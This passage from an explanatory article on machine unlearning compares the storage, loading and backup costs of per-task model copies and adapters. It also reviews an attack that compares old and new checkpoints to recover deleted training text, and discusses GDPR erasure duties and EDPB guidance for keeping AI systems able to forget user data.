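Many users will decide before the deadline. If 90% of them decide after 5 days and the rest wait for 30, the average is 7.5 days and the service holds 1,500 copies. Prompting users to decide early can cut storage to a quarter of what it would be if everyone waited 30 days, without changing the models.

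If the right to withdraw a task never expires, the service adds 73,000 copies every year and the total never levels off. Even if only 1% of tasks can be withdrawn forever, they add 730 copies a year, and after about eight years their copies outnumber all the others.

The table below shows how these figures change with model size. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with roughly 4, 7 and 13 billion weights, and the last row is for a hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights. The prices assume $25 per terabyte a month, which *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives as an upper limit based on Amazon's prices in May 2025.

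| Stored for each task | 6,000 open tasks | Cost per month | Added each year if the right never expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 40 MB | 0.24 TB | $6 | 2.9 TB |
| 4-billion-weight copy, 8 GB | 48 TB | $1,200 | 584 TB |
| 7-billion-weight copy, 14 GB | 84 TB | $2,100 | 1,022 TB |
| 13-billion-weight copy, 26 GB | 156 TB | $3,900 | 1,898 TB |
| Trillion-weight copy, 1 TB | 6,000 TB | $150,000 | 73,000 TB |

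When the store keeps growing, the total bill rises with the square of the running time. Over five years, storing the 14-gigabyte copies costs about $126,000 with the 30-day limit and about $3.8 million without it.

A time limit doesn't stop all growth, because Liu and colleagues' learner also keeps a replay buffer for every permanent task. If half of the daily tasks become permanent and each leaves 500 small images (1.5 megabytes in total), the buffers grow by 55 gigabytes a year. That is negligible next to 84 terabytes of full copies. But in a service that uses adapters, the buffers would take up more space than the adapters in less than five years.

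Adapters also tie the operator to old models, since each adapter works only with the frozen model it was trained with. An operator who replaces that model twice a year and never lets the right to withdraw expire will have ten retired models to maintain after five years. If the right expires after 30 days, the operator can delete each retired model 30 days after replacing it. The operator could instead distil each old adapter into a new one for the current model, probably with some loss of accuracy. Deletion would still be exact, provided the operator deletes both versions and the new adapter learned from no other revocable task.

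### Storage against computing time

Cho and colleagues argue that processor time, rather than storage, is the main constraint on continual learning today. They put the price of a machine with eight A100 graphics processors at more than $30 an hour. Storing one 14-gigabyte copy for 30 days costs 35 cents, which pays for 42 seconds on that machine. Training a network of this size on a new task will usually take longer, so storage is the smaller part of the cost of a revocable task. Even ten years of storage would cost $42, the price of 1.4 hours on the machine.

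Their argument is about storing old examples, though, and they count the need to store a separate model for each task among the limitations of other methods. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and varied how many of the 500 training images per class the learner could keep. They compared a replay learner, which keeps training the same network, with one that retrains from scratch on the stored and new images whenever a task arrives.

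| Images kept per class | Replay (%) | Training from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| 200 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 300 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 75.7 | 78.9 |

Cho and colleagues' results are relevant to deletion, although they didn't test it. A learner that always trains from scratch can forget any task exactly by removing that task's images and retraining, as long as it chose each task's images without looking at the other tasks. With 300 or more images per class, this learner was more accurate than the replay learner, so exact deletion would not have meant lower accuracy than replay.

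The system could instead store no copies and retrain fully once a month. The $2,100 a month that pays for 84 terabytes of copies would buy 70 hours on the eight-processor machine, so retraining would cost more than storage if a full run took longer than that. Users would also have to wait for the next run before the system forgot anything.

A large store of examples has another drawback for a system that runs for years. Cho and colleagues found that the more old examples a learner rehearsed, the worse it became at learning new tasks, because the old examples dominated its training. To counter this, they move weights that received weak training signals partway back to their earlier values, then average the weights over the rest of training. In Liu and colleagues' method, this problem would affect the main model but not the auxiliary copies, which train only on the new task.

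Cheap cloud storage is of little use to a phone or a robot that has to work on its own. A device with 100 gigabytes free can hold seven of the 14-gigabyte copies, or 2,500 adapters. If a robot's owner teaches it an average of one revocable task a week and decides whether to keep each one after four weeks, four tasks are open on average. But if tasks arrive at random, the robot needs room for nine copies to have enough space 99% of the time. That takes 126 gigabytes, while average use is 56. The cloud service with 6,000 open tasks needs only about 3% more space than its average use for the same reliability, because random variations largely cancel out among so many users.

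If the owner's right to withdraw never expires, full copies fill another 728 gigabytes each year, compared with about 2 gigabytes for adapters. The robot could upload old copies to the cloud, but then the treatment lessons would leave the house, and the owner would have to trust another company to delete them.

### Finding and loading the right copy

Keeping every copy ready to answer questions immediately costs much more than storing the copies on disk. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for five 14-gigabyte copies, so 6,000 copies need 1,200 processors. At $30 an hour for eight processors, that costs about $3.2 million a month, compared with $2,100 for disk space. In practice, most copies have to stay on disk until somebody needs them.

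At a reading speed of 5 gigabytes per second, loading one copy takes 2.8 seconds. If each task gets ten questions a day, a question arrives every 1.4 seconds, and nearly every one needs a copy that isn't in memory, so a single disk couldn't keep up. An adapter loads in 8 milliseconds, and a processor that already holds the frozen model has room for about 1,600 adapters. Four processors could therefore hold all 6,000 in memory, although answering questions would take up some of that room.

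Methods that merge task models after training must hold all the models in memory at once. Cho and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own single-model method on a sequence of eight language tasks. The merging methods needed graphics memory for eight models, while the single-model method needed memory for two and was 2 to 9% more accurate.

The system also has to choose which copy to use. When each user has a separate adapter, it can choose by login. Within one user's tasks, it has to choose by content, and a mistake can be embarrassing as well as unhelpful, for example if the robot uses the treatment copy to answer a visitor's question. A robot could reduce this risk by using that copy only when the owner asks for it.

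Li and colleagues' method, LUMoE, chooses adapters by the content of the question, but uses them to suppress knowledge that a model already has. For each deletion request, the operator trains an adapter that makes the model refuse questions about certain subjects, such as people or films. A commercial model, GLM-4V-Plus, extracts the subject's name from each incoming question and compares it with a list of forgotten subjects. If the name is on the list, the system switches on the matching adapter. Otherwise, the original model answers.

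LUMoE avoids a problem with repeated editing. Li and colleagues found that when they applied gradient ascent to one deletion request after another, the model's refusal score for the first request fell from 0.38 to 0.01. But LUMoE's original model keeps everything it knew, and the system sends questions to it whenever the router is unsure of the subject. Anyone who reads the list of forgotten subjects can also see exactly what users wanted to hide. Liu and colleagues' learner frees storage with each deletion, but LUMoE needs another adapter for each new request, which would add 2.9 terabytes a year at 200 requests a day.

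In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge all of these suppression adapters into one, which reduces the resources needed to answer questions. After 100 requests, their version of the image-and-text model Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 28.7% of questions about images from the latest request, down from 89.1%. On material it was supposed to keep, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 75.6%.

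The system uses only one adapter to answer questions, but the operator must store all the earlier adapters to rebuild it after each request. The adapters also affect one another's subjects. When Wang and colleagues left one out of the merger, the model still partly failed on the subject it was meant to suppress. Like LUMoE, the method is approximate, and anyone who obtains the files can remove the merged adapter and question the original model.

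### Old copies that outlive the deletion

Exact deletion protects the user only if every model version trained on the deleted data is also deleted. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker can learn from having a model's old and new versions. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models on several text collections, then fine-tuned the original pretrained models again without a tenth of the text. The new versions revealed very little of the deleted text on their own. But an attacker with both versions recovered more of it than one with only the old version, in some cases twice as much. The attack also worked on simulated medical records.

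This is consistent with the definition of exact unlearning, which covers only the new model. But a deletion can make an old version more dangerous than it was before, because an attacker can compare it with the new one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same weakness in small linear classifiers. Wu and colleagues want tests of unlearning to include attackers who have earlier checkpoints. They also point out that an attacker may not need the old weights. Detailed outputs saved from earlier queries can be enough, and an operator can't delete those.

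Liu and colleagues' method creates a similar pair of models before any deletion. The main model and the treatment copy differ only because of the treatment lessons and whatever the main model has learned since. Wu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but a thief who took both files might learn even more about the treatment, because little else contributes to the difference between them.

The copy may also remain on several machines. A service that loads copies on demand may leave one in the memory or disk cache of every machine that used it. Backups last longer still. If the operator backs up each copy once and keeps the backup for 90 days after deleting the original, the backups hold

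$$200 \times (30 + 90) = 24{,}000$$

copies, or 336 terabytes, four times as much as the live system. They include 18,000 copies that the operator has already deleted from it.

Privacy regulators have found this problem in ordinary databases too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities, and in 2025, 32 of them examined how organisations delete personal data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers from 764 organisations. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups, and many organisations waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, because it has to stay intact in case of an attack. If a backup is left unchanged for this reason, the EDPB wants the organisation to keep track of deletion requests and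 reapply them to any system it restores.

A robot restored from a backup that still holds the deleted copies would remember the treatment again. It is safest not to back up short-lived copies, if the owner can accept losing a task when a disk fails. Alternatively, the operator can encrypt each copy with its own key and leave the keys out of long-term backups. Deleting a 32-byte key then makes every backup of that copy unreadable, provided that nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted version. All 6,000 keys take up less than 200 kilobytes. Backups of replay buffers need the same care.

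### What European law requires

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists six grounds for a request. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn consent where no other legal basis applies. Five groups of exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more if necessary, but Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay".

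None of these grounds expires after 30 days. The operator set the time limit that keeps the service at 6,000 copies, and the legal right can outlast it. If the operator deletes all unconfirmed tasks on day 31, the store levels off and no exact deletion remains to be done. If it merges them into the main model instead, it still saves space, but users may later have a right to erasure that the system can't carry out exactly. Even a user who chose to make a task permanent may withdraw consent a year later.

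The learner can only delete a whole task, but the law protects each person whose data is in it. The treatment lessons may contain the nurse's voice as well as the owner's. If only the nurse asks for erasure, the operator has to either delete the whole copy trained on those lessons or retrain it without the recordings of the nurse, which is possible only if the operator still has the rest of the lessons.

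Whether a trained model is itself personal data is still unsettled. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asks regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. Regulators should consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, and an operator can't simply assert that its model is anonymous.

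The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Such a model can't be anonymous because its purpose is to reproduce something about that person. A copy that helps one owner with one medical treatment seems close to this example. If regulators agree, each of the 6,000 auxiliary copies is a record of personal data, with its own duties of security and erasure. The main model, which has learned from many users, might qualify as anonymous after testing.

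The EDPB returned to the question in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the answer may differ between organisations, because the same data can be personal for a party that can identify someone and anonymous for a party that can't. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

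Wu and colleagues' attack shows why that could matter for unlearning. Someone with only the retrained model can extract very little about the deleted person, while someone who kept the old version can extract much more. An operator with old checkpoints in its backups would therefore have a weaker case for calling its models anonymous than a customer who received only the new model. Regulators haven't necessarily adopted this reading of the draft.

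It is also unclear how thorough the deletion has to be. Article 17 requires erasing data but has no equivalent of $\varepsilon$ or of matching distributions. The EDPB's opinion lists unlearning among the voluntary measures that can help an operator justify using personal data. One of its examples is techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. A technique on that list doesn't necessarily satisfy Article 17.

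Regulators have stronger powers when an operator trained on personal data unlawfully. They can order the operator to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators can consider the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. An operator that kept the unlawful material in one adapter could argue that deleting this adapter is enough, but an operator with a single merged model couldn't make that argument.

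The frozen model under the adapters may contain the same person's data if its developer trained it on text from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, confirms that the GDPR applies when such text includes personal data. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* notes that the EU is negotiating reforms that could alter core concepts of the GDPR.

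In October 2026, the UK's Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI, which also cover people's rights over their data. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds them broadly similar to the EU's, with differences in documentation and practical detail. Regulators are now also looking at systems much more like the household robot. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents, personalised tools and the training of related models.

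### What record of a deletion may the operator keep?

Liu and colleagues' learner keeps no trace of a withdrawn task. The EDPB, however, recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and lists automatic proof of deletion as good practice. The operator also needs some record to repeat the deletion after restoring a backup. But a record that names the treatment would defeat the owner's purpose.

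The two aims are easier to reconcile if the record is stored outside the learner. The operator can give each copy a random number when creating it, and log only that number and the dates of the request and the deletion. After restoring a backup, the system deletes any copy whose number is in the log. If the log is on a different machine, the robot's technician sees nothing about the treatment. But the log still records the deletion, so the operator as a whole doesn't meet the strictest version of exact unlearning.

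It is less clear how long the operator may keep such a log. The operator needs the numbers at least until the last backup containing the copies has expired, which is 90 days in the example above. The exception for legal claims may justify keeping proof of the request for longer, in case the user complains that the data wasn't deleted, but keeping the deleted copy itself for that purpose would be much harder to justify. Article 17 has no rule on what such a record may contain, so the safest log holds only what the operator needs to repeat and prove the deletion.

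### Which design suits which system?

A household robot or a phone has few users, little storage and usually no archive of old lessons. One adapter per revocable task on a frozen model suits it best, because even years of open tasks need only a few gigabytes, and deletion requires neither training data nor a connection to the cloud. If adapters can't learn the task well enough, full copies are feasible only with a short time limit.

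For an online assistant with many customers, it may be better to store one adapter per customer. With 10,000 customers, 40-megabyte adapters take up 400 gigabytes, however many tasks each person adds. No time limit is necessary, and the system can use the login to choose which adapter to load. But it can exactly forget a customer's lessons only all at once, unless the customer still has the lessons they want to keep and can train a new adapter on them.

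A company that trains one shared model and may lawfully keep its training data can handle deletion requests in batches, retraining once per batch and using shards or checkpoints to shorten each run. This works well when requests are few, because the resources needed depend on how often the company retrains rather than on how many tasks might need deletion. If the system only has to classify inputs using features from a good frozen network, ridge regression needs even fewer resources.

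Systems that can't keep old data and need all their tasks to build on one another usually can't offer exact deletion. Their operators should offer approximate deletion and tell users that it is approximate before those users teach the system anything sensitive.

Publishing a model's weights restricts exact forgetting more than any storage limit does. Wu and colleagues note that people who download open-weight models often keep earlier versions, and the developer cannot delete those copies. A developer who plans to release a model should keep tasks that may need to be forgotten in separate adapters and leave those adapters out of the release.
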